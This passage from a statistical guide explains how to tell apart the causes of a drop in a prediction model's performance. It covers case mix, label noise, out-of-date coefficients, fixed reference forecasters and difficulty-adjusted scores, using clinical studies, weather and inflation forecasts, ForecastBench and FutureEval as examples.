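| Outcome depends on a different, unrecorded input | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

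In three of these rows, the observed and refitted c agree and both are below the model-based c. The labels may be noisier, the outcome may be less predictable, or the outcome may depend on something nobody recorded. Only a relabelling audit or new inputs can separate these explanations.

The old model may also have been overconfident from the start. A supplement to *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2020), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example in which the true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that predicts the square of each risk puts patients in the correct order and has a c of 0.833, but the paper's formulas give it a model-based c of 0.875. Recalibration would close the gap without changing the ranking. Comparing the model-based c with the observed c on held-out earlier data shows whether such a gap is new.

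A change in the base rate can also make the AUC and the model-based c differ. When the base rate fell from 10% to 5% for the detector in the section on base rates, its AUC stayed at 0.875, but its model-based c would have dropped to 0.847 with the old forecasts of 0.64 and 0.023. Correcting the forecasts for the new base rate makes the two figures agree again, so that correction should come first.

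Observed and model-based c can agree even when the model could be improved. If an input that the model ignores starts to predict the outcome, the average true risk at each predicted risk may stay the same. The two values would then still match, and only the refitted c would be higher.

### Head injuries and a test misled by case mix

Vergouwe and colleagues demonstrated their benchmarks on an international trial and a North American trial of the drug tirilazad in patients with head injuries. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, reused the international trial to examine a rival method, a permutation test that other researchers had proposed the year before.

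The test shuffles patients between the development and validation sets, fits a model to the shuffled development set and calculates its c on the shuffled validation set. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled results below the original model's actual c. If it is under 0.05, the test rejects the hypothesis that the two populations are alike, and the analyst is supposed to update the model.

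Nieboer and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data with one input, using 40, 100 or 200 patients per set.

| Change in the validation set | c at development | Observed c | Model-based c | Test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92–0.93 | 5–6% |
| Input 1.5 times as spread out, effect a third weaker | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1–3% |
| Input three-quarters as spread out, same effect | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88–0.89 | 18–39% |

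The test flagged the model for an update most often when the model was still correct, and hardly ever when its coefficient was wrong. In the second row, the wider spread and the weaker effect cancel exactly (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), so c stays the same and a test based only on c cannot detect the weaker effect. More data made the false alarms in the last row more frequent, because c had really fallen even though the model was still correct.

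Yet refitting would not have raised c in the second row, because with a single input, a refitted model puts patients in the same order as the old one. The gap of 0.04 is a reason to recalibrate the predictions, but not evidence that a new model would rank patients better.

Nieboer and colleagues then used data from the international tirilazad trial to fit a model that predicts death within six months from age, motor response and pupil reaction. Its c statistic was 0.71 at development and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Some of those results are below.

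| Study | Observed c | Model-based c | Refitted c | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIUS | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

TIUS is apparently the North American tirilazad trial. The model performed slightly better there than in the development data, about as well as its predicted risks implied, and refitting did not improve it. In SLIN, the c-statistic fell by three points. Judging by the model-based c-statistic, two of those points were due to the patients being more alike. The permutation test still rejected the model.

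In HIT I, by contrast, the model's c-statistic was 0.01 higher than at development, so the test showed no problem. But the patients' risks varied more, so the model should have reached 0.77. A refitted model reached 0.79. In PHARMOS, refitting recovered only 0.02 of the 0.07 lost, and case mix explains another 0.01. The remaining 0.04 is consistent with noisier outcomes or a weaker link between the inputs and death.

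Nieboer and colleagues conclude that incorrect coefficients had a substantial influence in eight of the ten studies where the test found nothing. That count is too high for a team deciding whether to retrain, because in five of the eight, including APOE, the model did better than its predictions implied, and refitting added at most two points. Refitting added three to seven points in the other three, but even these gains may be too large if the refitted models were scored on the patients used to fit them. Nieboer and colleagues treat the refitted c as an upper bound, and a monitoring team should calculate it on set-aside cases.

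The observed c is unreliable in small groups. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) recalibrates the predictions for each hospital, drawing partly on data from the other hospitals, and calculates the model-based c from the recalibrated risks. In simulations with 200 patients per hospital, the typical error of this estimate was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for the observed c. In another head-injury trial, CRASH, a model fitted to European patients had an expected c of 0.85 in Europe and 0.83 elsewhere. After recalibration to the patients outside Europe, their expected c was 0.78. Case mix therefore explains about 0.02 of the 0.07 difference.

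A quicker check is to compare the standard deviation of the predicted log odds in the two periods, since a smaller spread usually means a lower c even for a correct model. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2014) did this for a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. In one validation study, the predicted log odds had almost the same spread as at development (1.47 against 1.45) and almost the same average, so they did not show that fewer patients had a clot (16%, compared with 22% at development).

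### Brain haemorrhages in fourteen studies

De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, show how much a model's measured performance can depend on where researchers test it. They used data on 11,931 patients from 14 studies of bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. They trained a model on 13 of the studies to predict poor recovery and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each study. The c-statistic expected for similar patients was 0.77, but the observed values ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

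The table includes the calibration slope, which measures how much the actual log odds rise when the predicted log odds rise by one. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| Study | Observed c | Model-based c | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMASH | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Leeds | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| ISAT | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| IHAST | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| SHOP | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.31 |

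Judging by De Winkel and colleagues' figures, case mix seems to explain the poor result in IHAST but not those in IMASH and Leeds. They instead attribute the IMASH and Leeds results to case mix and the IHAST result to miscalibration. The model-based c already allows for case mix, so case mix can't explain a gap between it and the observed c. In IMASH, the patients were varied enough for a c of 0.78, but the predictions were almost unrelated to the outcomes. IHAST admitted only patients in good clinical condition, which removed one of the main differences the model relies on. Its model-based c was therefore low, and the observed c was slightly higher.

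Chance could explain the result in Leeds, which had only 117 patients and a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.79, but not the result in IMASH, where the interval was 0.45 to 0.59. IMASH had not recorded the size or location of the aneurysm, so de Winkel and colleagues filled in those values statistically. But the model still reached 0.76 in the Utrecht study, which lacked three of the six inputs. A model that uses age and condition on admission should beat guessing, so IMASH's data are worth checking for coding errors. A refitted c for IMASH would help, because a value that was also near 0.5 would mean the recorded inputs and outcomes were barely related.

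### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

The model-based c needs no outcomes, so a team can calculate it as soon as predictions are made. Other metrics can be estimated the same way. Expected accuracy is the average of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and expected precision is the average predicted risk among the flagged cases. These estimates are useful when outcomes take months to arrive, as loan defaults do.

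*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that nobody can estimate performance without labels if the data may change arbitrarily. Any estimate requires an assumption, such as that the model's probabilities are still calibrated on the new data. The paper adds that calibration is particularly hard to maintain when the data shift.

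When the assumption holds, the estimate can be very good. In the first section's example of an input shift, a larger share of hard cases lowered the best model's accuracy from 87% to 75%. If that model reports the right probability for each case, the expected accuracy calculated from its predicted probabilities also falls from 87% to 75%, and this calculation doesn't require any outcomes.

The team could instead assume that only the base rate has changed. The detector with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flagged 12.5% of cases at first and 8.75% later. If its true and false positive rates have not changed, the new base rate must be (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 5%, and the team can calculate the new precision of 0.46 without any labels. If it had trusted the old forecasts, it would have expected a precision of 0.64.

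Neither assumption allows for a change in the outcomes of otherwise identical cases. In worlds N and S, the inputs stay the same and the model still predicts 0.9 for everyone, so its expected accuracy is 90% while its real accuracy is 70%. Expected accuracy does not reflect new label noise either. If 10% of labels are flipped in the example with risks of 0.1 and 0.9, expected accuracy stays at 90% while measured accuracy falls to 82%. A less predictable outcome, with true risks of 0.18 and 0.82, would give the same two figures.

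Even a pure input shift can violate the assumption. Suppose a model forecasts 0.5 for a group in which half the people have a risk of 0.2 and half a risk of 0.8. The forecast is right on average, but if the higher-risk people later make up three-quarters of the group, the average risk rises to 0.65, though nobody's risk has changed. Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider it unrealistic for predictions to be right for every combination of inputs, so some error of this kind is likely whenever the inputs shift.

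A team that uses these estimates should save them and compare them with the measured scores once the outcomes are known. If expected accuracy was 75% and measured accuracy is 74%, the new mix of cases probably explains the fall from 87%. If measured accuracy is 65%, the forecasts no longer match the recorded outcomes, and the team needs to refit the model and relabel a sample of cases to find out why.

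## Using a fixed reference forecaster when retraining is impossible

Sometimes a team can't build a later-period reference model. A supplier may own the deployed model, there may be too few new outcomes to fit a model, or the forecaster may be a person. The team can still pick a second forecaster, keep it unchanged, score both forecasters on the same cases in every period and track the difference between their scores.

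Suppose a model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.20 while the reference forecaster's worsens from 0.12 to 0.18. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02. The later cases were probably harder, and the model's score worsened slightly less than the reference's.

This conclusion assumes that the reference has not become outdated. Let D be the rise in Brier score that harder cases cause for both forecasters, M the model's further rise from being out of date, and R the reference's. Then

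D + M = 0.05 and D + R = 0.06

Subtracting gives M − R = −0.01, and we can learn nothing more from the scores. If R is zero, the model has not aged. If ageing worsened the reference's score by 0.02, then D is 0.04 and M is 0.01, so the model has also aged, but more slowly.

The calculation also assumes that harder cases worsen both forecasters' scores equally. When an outcome has probability η and a forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is η(1 − η) + (p − η)². The first term is the same for both forecasters and cancels in the difference between their scores, but the second depends on the forecast. In world N from the first section, the outcome probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 for every case and the model always forecasts 0.9. Suppose the reference always forecasts 0.8. The model's score goes from 0.09 to 0.25 and the reference's from 0.10 to 0.22, so the model falls from 0.01 ahead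 to 0.03 behind. The model loses its lead because the more cautious forecaster's score worsens less when outcomes become less certain, and recalibration would fix that.

World S produces the same four scores, even though refitting the model could raise its accuracy there by ten points. The reference forecaster treats A and B alike, as the model does, so it can't show that the two have diverged.

### Weather forecasts from frozen software

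Weather centres have an unusually good fixed reference. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) regularly upgrades its forecasting system, and some seasons are easier to predict than others, so a better score this winter could come from the upgrade or from more predictable weather.

ECMWF's evaluation reports compare the operational forecasts with forecasts from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by running one version of the software over decades of observations. The ERA-Interim reanalysis used a version from 2006, and its successor, ERA5, uses one from 2016 and continues to the present. ECMWF runs forecasts of up to ten days from the reanalysis and scores them on the same dates as the operational ones. Suppose the skill of the operational forecasts drops from 80 to 78 while that of the reanalysis forecasts drops from 74 to 70. Then the weather was harder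 to predict, and upgrades increased the operational system's lead from six points to eight.

ECMWF also runs its current ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, for the same calendar dates in the previous 20 years. Since the same version of the software produces all of these "reforecasts", upgrades can't explain why some years score better than others.

The laws of physics in the frozen software are as valid now as they were in 2016, so R should be close to zero. But new satellites improve the starting conditions of both systems, so the frozen system's scores can rise even if the weather is no easier to predict. The difference between the two systems' scores excludes this shared gain, but it includes any benefit from new instruments whose data the old software can't use, which is a mild form of ageing.

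### Inflation became easier and harder to forecast

Economists usually compare a model with a simple rule, because they have no frozen forecasting software for the economy to use as a reference. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) compared forecasts of American inflation before and after the mid-1980s. Errors were smaller in the later period because inflation had become less volatile. But models that used other economic data, such as unemployment, improved on simple forecasts by less than they had before.

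A model's error can fall even as the model loses its advantage over a simple rule. In an invented example, the model's mean squared error falls from 4 to 1 while the rule's falls from 5 to 1. The model's typical error has halved (from 2 to 1, taking square roots), but its 20% advantage in mean squared error is gone. Someone monitoring only the model's error would report a large improvement and miss this loss.

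The lost advantage doesn't prove that the models had gone out of date, because the simple rule had changed in quality too. Stock and Watson describe inflation as a slowly moving trend plus temporary fluctuations:

inflationₜ = trendₜ + temporaryₜ, where trendₜ = trendₜ₋₁ + stepₜ

After the mid-1980s the steps in the trend became much smaller. The latest quarter is the best guide to the next when the trend moves a lot, but an average of several quarters works better when it hardly moves, because the temporary fluctuations partly cancel. One popular rule forecasts that inflation will equal its average over the past four quarters. This rule did poorly against other simple forecasts in the 1970s but, unchanged, did well against them after 1984. In the notation above, its R was negative, so every model compared with it appeared to have declined.

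### Testing for a forecast breakdown

A team without a second forecaster can use the model's own training error as the reference. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) defines the "surprise loss" as the model's loss on a new case minus its average loss on the cases used to fit it. The model has a "forecast breakdown" if its average surprise loss is significantly above zero.

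They separate several causes: changes in the model's true coefficients, other changes such as noisier outcomes, and overfitting. For a linear model with k coefficients, fitted to m cases with noise variance σ² and scored by squared error, the expected surprise loss is roughly

error from changed coefficients + rise in noise variance + 2kσ²/m

The last term corrects for a fitted model's tendency to do slightly better on its training cases than on new ones. With ten coefficients, 200 cases and a noise variance of 1, the term is 0.1 even if nothing has changed, so a team that leaves it out will detect false breakdowns.

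The test reacts to the sum, so it can't separate a changed coefficient from noisier outcomes. The linear example in the section on splitting a drop has the same limit. Subtracting a reference forecaster's surprise loss on the same cases would cancel the rise in noise variance and leave the difference in how well the two forecasters fit. Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to inflation forecasts based on unemployment, found a breakdown, and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates.

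### ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty

In all of these examples, both forecasters predict the same cases, but often they don't. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem in a geopolitical forecasting tournament where people chose their own questions. Someone who picks easy questions gets a good Brier score without being a good forecaster.

When language models make forecasts, the choice of questions can affect scores more than the choice of model. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores on its main set of questions to the question and 0.5% to the model, though it compared only seven models. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, puts the share due to question difficulty at 62%.

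ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, faces this problem because it compares models released years apart. Every two weeks it asks about future events. Half of the questions are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from data series such as share prices. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which people and models answered the same questions and the benchmark compared their raw Brier scores. Those scores stopped being comparable as new models arrived and answered newer questions.

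According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the benchmark now adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model. If b(i, j) is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, the model is

b(i, j) = aᵢ + dⱼ + error

Here aᵢ is how badly forecaster i does in general, and dⱼ is how hard question j is. The adjusted score is the average of b(i, j) − dⱼ over the questions that forecaster i answered. Adding a constant to every a and subtracting it from every d leaves the fit unchanged, so only differences between forecasters are meaningful.

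Forecasters who answered questions from more than one round make the estimate possible. In this invented example, the human forecasters and the newer model have no questions in common, but an older model answered both sets:

| Average Brier score | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | – | 0.14 |

The older model did 0.05 worse on the 2026 questions, so the fixed-effects model treats them as 0.05 harder. The newer model's score of 0.14 is then equivalent to 0.09 on the 2024 questions, which is slightly better than the humans' score, although its raw score is worse. Without the older model, or a chain of others like it, nobody could compare the newer model with the humans.

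This result assumes that the older model, which is the fixed reference, has not become out of date. If 0.02 of the rise in its score came from out-of-date knowledge, the 2026 questions were only 0.03 harder. The newer model's equivalent score is then 0.11, and the humans are ahead. Language models do become out of date, because the events they learned about in training recede into the past. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a critique of ForecastBench, explains that the benchmark limits this problem by leaving models out of its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. This makes each reference model more reliable, but comparisons across several years then need a longer chain of reference models, and errors can build up along it.

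For market questions on the main "tournament" leaderboard, the market itself is the reference. If f is the forecast, m the market price on the day forecasts are due and o the outcome, the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)²

Anyone who submits that day's market price scores exactly zero, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. This method needs no chain of models, but it relies on market prices being equally good forecasts in 2024 and 2026. If traders have improved, a later forecaster needs more skill to get the same adjusted score.

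Dominus reports that in the organisers' simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

### Human forecasts from 2024

The dispute over ForecastBench is mostly about its comparison with superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered its questions only once, in July 2024. In 2025, their adjusted Brier score was 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had a score of 0.101. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had no questions in common, so their relative performance was extrapolated entirely through other models.

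In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. On its overall score, a test of the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41.

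Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench compares improving machines with human forecasts from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. ECMWF keeps running its frozen system on new weather, whereas ForecastBench has only the superforecasters' old answers, so nobody can find out how the same people, working in the same way, would have done on the 2026 questions.

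An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters. Tuning a model to those templates would improve its adjusted score, because the adjustment removes only the difficulty that forecasters share.

The organisers largely accept the point about the snapshot. Their July announcement says that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and that the results are more consistent with parity than with the machines being ahead. They also announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

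Even the adjusted figures on the leaderboard can mislead anyone who compares them across dates. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all questions, C, back to the adjusted score and converts the total to a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier) × 100

On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Dominus traced the fall to C, which had risen by about 37% as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score was still −0.0173, meaning they had beaten the market by that much on the 57 questions resolved so far. The index had reintroduced the effect of question difficulty that the adjustment had removed, so the adjusted score is the figure to track.

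### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters on the tournament leaderboard the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. They said that repeating the price works because markets are accurate, but reveals little about a model's own ability.

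Dominus compared the organisers' own models with and without the market price on the same questions. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so most of these models did worse than the price they were given. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

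The market score rewards copying, as critics conclude, because the prompt includes an accurate forecast. The difficulty adjustment doesn't cause this. It subtracts the same amount from every forecaster's score on a given set of questions, so a copier ranks exactly where it would by raw Brier score. The adjustment makes copying easier to spot, since a forecaster that copies the current price scores zero.

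According to Dominus, the organisers reply that systems on the tournament leaderboard may use tools and look up prices anyway, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. They say they subtract the market's full error because a forecaster should rank above the market only by beating it. For models without tools or market prices, they kept a separate "baseline" leaderboard that uses fixed effects for market questions too. They told Dominus that they plan to retire it, which would remove the better test of what a model can do unaided.

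Subtracting the market's whole error also corrects too much. When the market's squared error on a question was one unit higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.67 higher, so forecasters who happen to get hard questions look better than they should. This is probably partly because forecasters are cautious. Someone who always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. Their adjusted score is about 0.25 if the market said 98% and was right, but zero if the market also said 50%.

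When Dominus reweighted the questions to match the whole pool, the superforecasters' lead over the market rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Sampling error matters far more. Cassi's lead was 0.0220, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403, and the superforecasters' interval ran from 0.0016 to 0.0354. The intervals mostly overlap, so we can't tell from the market questions which of the two is better.

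The fixed-effects model for dataset questions has the same weakness, because it assumes that a hard question worsens every forecaster's score by the same amount. Bo and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which questions also differ in how sharply they separate good forecasters from poor ones. This model needs more data per question, and it still can't compare groups that aren't linked by shared questions or forecasters.

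### Scoring both sides on the same questions

Most of these steps are unnecessary when both forecasters can answer the same questions. Murphy tested a forecasting system called BLF on two sets of ForecastBench questions, A and B. Two rival systems had each answered only one of the sets. The table shows BLF's lead in Brier Index points.

| Rival | Questions it answered | Lead, using all of BLF's questions | Lead on shared questions |
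|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | A | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Foresight | B | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Set A was harder for BLF than set B, so the unpaired comparison doubled BLF's apparent lead over Grok and understated its lead over Foresight. On the shared questions, BLF's lead over Grok was not statistically significant.

A crowd can also serve as the reference forecaster. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores each forecast against the crowd's median forecast on the same question at the same time. The timing matters because a question usually becomes easier as its deadline approaches.

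FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, applies paired scoring to people and machines. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, which prevented the bots from copying them, and picked the bot team by its results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not decide who was in it. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

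100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots forecast a 60% chance and the professionals forecast 70%, the bots score −15 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
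| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which found no significant difference between the two sides that summer (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the result is compatible with a true lead of six points for either side. The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

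FutureEval supports the claim of near-parity in 2026 better than ForecastBench does, because it avoids the chain of intermediate models and the copying of its human reference. Its bots could still look up public market prices, and they had an hour and a half per question, while the professionals had three days.

The trend between seasons is harder to interpret than any single row. Pairing cancels the difficulty both sides share within a season, but one season's questions may still leave more room for disagreement than another's. If nearly every answer is obvious, the score will be close to zero even when one side is much better. The professionals aren't a fixed reference either, since they could improve or tire from one season to the next. The rise from −20 to about zero is too large to dismiss, but the table alone can't show how much of it came from better bots, different questions or changes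 among the professionals.

Entering one unchanged bot in every season would help show whether newer bots had improved. Metaculus already runs dozens of its own bots, with a prompt that has stayed much the same since 2024. If the gap between an old bot and the professionals stayed the same while the gap for newer bots narrowed, the improvement would be due to the newer bots. But the old bot's training data would be further out of date each season, and its web searches would make up for only part of that.

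## Working through one alarm from start to decision

In this invented example, a company uses a model to predict whether a customer's request will need a specialist. Staff record whether it did when they close the request. In both the earlier and the later period, half of all requests need a specialist. The model's accuracy has fallen from 88.0% to 81.0%, measured on 10,000 labelled requests from each period.

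The team checks the data pipeline first, because a software fault can look like any of the other causes. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) gives an example in which a company's model picks customers who seem likely to leave, and the number of special offers sent to them jumps by 22% in a week. The team won't know for another month which customers actually left. It retrained the model four days before the jump, so the model is probably not out of date. Recorded customer activity has dropped, but neither customers' ages nor public holidays explain the drop. When the team reruns the model on data saved before a recent software update, the number of offers returns to normal, because the update had damaged the activity data.

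The team with the 81.0% model finds no such fault. Staff closed every request in both samples at least 90 days ago, so late outcomes are not the problem either. The base rate is still 50%, so a change in the base rate alone can't explain the drop.

The base rate can stay steady even when other things have changed. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) applied a risk score fitted to a 2015 survey of American high-school students to later surveys. The share of students reporting a suicide attempt was 8.6% in 2015 and 8.9% in 2019. They estimated that changes in students' other answers would have raised this share by 1.1 percentage points, but a change in how those answers related to attempts lowered it by about 0.8.

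### Dividing the seven points

Next, reviewers relabel 500 requests from each period, shuffled together. They find 10 wrong labels in the earlier sample and 30 in the later one, with about as many errors in each direction, so the flip rate has risen from 2% to 6%. By the label-flip formula, the model's true accuracy in the earlier period was 89.6%. With the same true accuracy and 6% of labels wrong, measured accuracy would be 84.8%, so the extra label errors account for 3.2 points of the fall.

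The team then trains a reference model of the same kind on as many later requests as the deployed model was trained on. It scores 83.0% on the same 10,000 later requests, so retraining would recover 2.0 points. The remaining 1.8 points reflect harder inputs or less predictable outcomes, at least for this kind of model.

| Part of the fall | Points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More label errors | 3.2 | 1.0 |
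| Recoverable by retraining | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Harder inputs or less predictable outcomes | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Whole fall | 7.0 | 0.5 |

The comparison of the two models is the most precise because both answer the same requests. Suppose exactly one model is right on 600 of the 10,000 requests, the reference model on 400 and the deployed model on 200. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √600/10,000, or about 0.25 percentage points. It would be 0.54 points if each model had been tested on a separate sample. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the unpaired method to judging two people by their marks on different years' exams, one of which may have been easier. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the same requests are hard for both models, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains.

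The fall between periods is less precise because it compares different requests, so the sampling errors of the two scores do not cancel. The audit is the least precise because it covers 500 requests per period instead of 10,000, and its estimate is based on only 40 wrong labels.

The 1.8 points are what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so the audit's uncertainty affects them too. Their 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.9, which means the later requests may not have been harder. Relabelling 2,000 requests per period would cut the standard error from 1.1 to 0.7, enough to distinguish 1.8 points from zero.

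These standard errors don't allow for the possibility that the assumption behind the 3.2 points is wrong. That estimate is based on staff mislabeling requests independently of the model's mistakes, but both staff and the model may get ambiguous requests wrong. If 12% of the requests that the model gets wrong also have a wrong label, twice the overall rate, the extra label errors explain only 1.9 points and the unexplained part grows to 3.1. The later audit sample is too small to settle the question. It contains only about 75 of the model's real mistakes, and the reviewers would expect to find four or five wrong labels among them if the errors are independent and nine if the rate is 12%.

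### From finding to action

The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* likens using the same fix for every decline in performance to treating a patient without a diagnosis. The table matches each finding to an action.

| Finding | Action | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The input data are faulty | Repair the data supply or roll back the update | No fault found |
| More labels are wrong | Repair the labels and score the model again | Yes, about 3.2 points |
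| The ranking holds, but the probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate | Check again after repairing the labels |
| A reference model does better on the same cases | Retrain, if the gain is worth the cost | Yes, 2.0 points |
| The labels are sound and a well-trained reference model does no better | Seek new inputs | Perhaps, up to 1.8 points |
| Performance is too low for safe use, overall or in one group | Restrict or suspend use | Depends on the minimum the company needs |
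| Nothing more is recoverable, but the model is still useful | Accept the lower ceiling and reset the alarm | Only after the repairs |

Repairing the labels comes before recalibrating the model. With 6% of labels flipped, 90% of the requests that truly have a 95% chance of needing a specialist are recorded as needing one. Recalibrating to those records would teach the model to predict 90% for these requests, which would be too low once staff recorded outcomes properly again.

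Recalibration often can't raise accuracy, though it can when wrong probabilities have put cases on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed three models of complications after surgery at American veterans' hospitals from 2014 to 2023, and updated them only by recalibration. This restored both calibration and accuracy for hospital readmission. For deaths and pneumonia, it kept the probabilities calibrated but did not restore accuracy.

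Whether to retrain also depends on cost. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) expresses this cost as the number of wrong predictions a team would tolerate to avoid retraining. In the invented case, the reference model's 2.0-point lead on noisy labels corresponds to about 2.3 points of true accuracy, or roughly 230 fewer real mistakes per 10,000 requests. If the team would tolerate 150 mistakes to avoid retraining, then retraining is worthwhile within one period.

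They also describe a case where retraining is a waste because only the mix of inputs has become harder, as in the first section's example of easy and hard cases. Their method therefore leaves out the part of the expected error that the current cases would have had under the old data.

The company should also test the new model on any older kinds of request that it still receives. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that updates its medical imaging model with data from another hospital's new scanners, which may make the model worse for its own patients. The paper proposes a warning score based on how much the old and new models' outputs differ and how far the inputs have shifted. The score assumes that only the inputs have changed, and the company has outcomes for both periods, so comparing the models' errors directly would be better.

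After the company repairs its labels and retrains, measured accuracy should be about 86.0%, two points below the original 88.0%, and true accuracy would be 87.5%. If the company needs at least 88%, the model would be unfit for use even though retraining has recovered all it can. The company would have to find better inputs or send some requests straight to people.

A team sometimes has to restrict a model's use before it knows why performance fell. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the views of an expert group convened by Britain's medicines regulator. They say that a sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system may justify suspending it at once, while a small, gradual one may need only closer monitoring and planned recalibration. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that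 its users temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### If the reference model has a tenth of the data

Suppose the company has only a tenth as many later requests for training, and the reference model scores 81.3%. Retraining then seems to recover only 0.3 points, and the unexplained part grows from 1.8 to 3.5 points. To check whether the small training set explains the low recovery, the team can train a third model on an equally small sample of earlier requests. If that model scores 79.1% on the later requests, training on recent data adds 2.2 points at this sample size, and the deployed model may well be out of date.

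Ma and colleagues found that refitting a model on a small sample can make it worse. When they refitted the whole 2015 score to 250 students from a later survey, its AUC fell by about 0.04. Samples of that size typically included only 19 to 27 students who had reported an attempt. Adjusting only the average predicted risk gave better results than refitting in all 50 repetitions for each of the four later surveys. They recommend the simplest update that corrects the observed problem.

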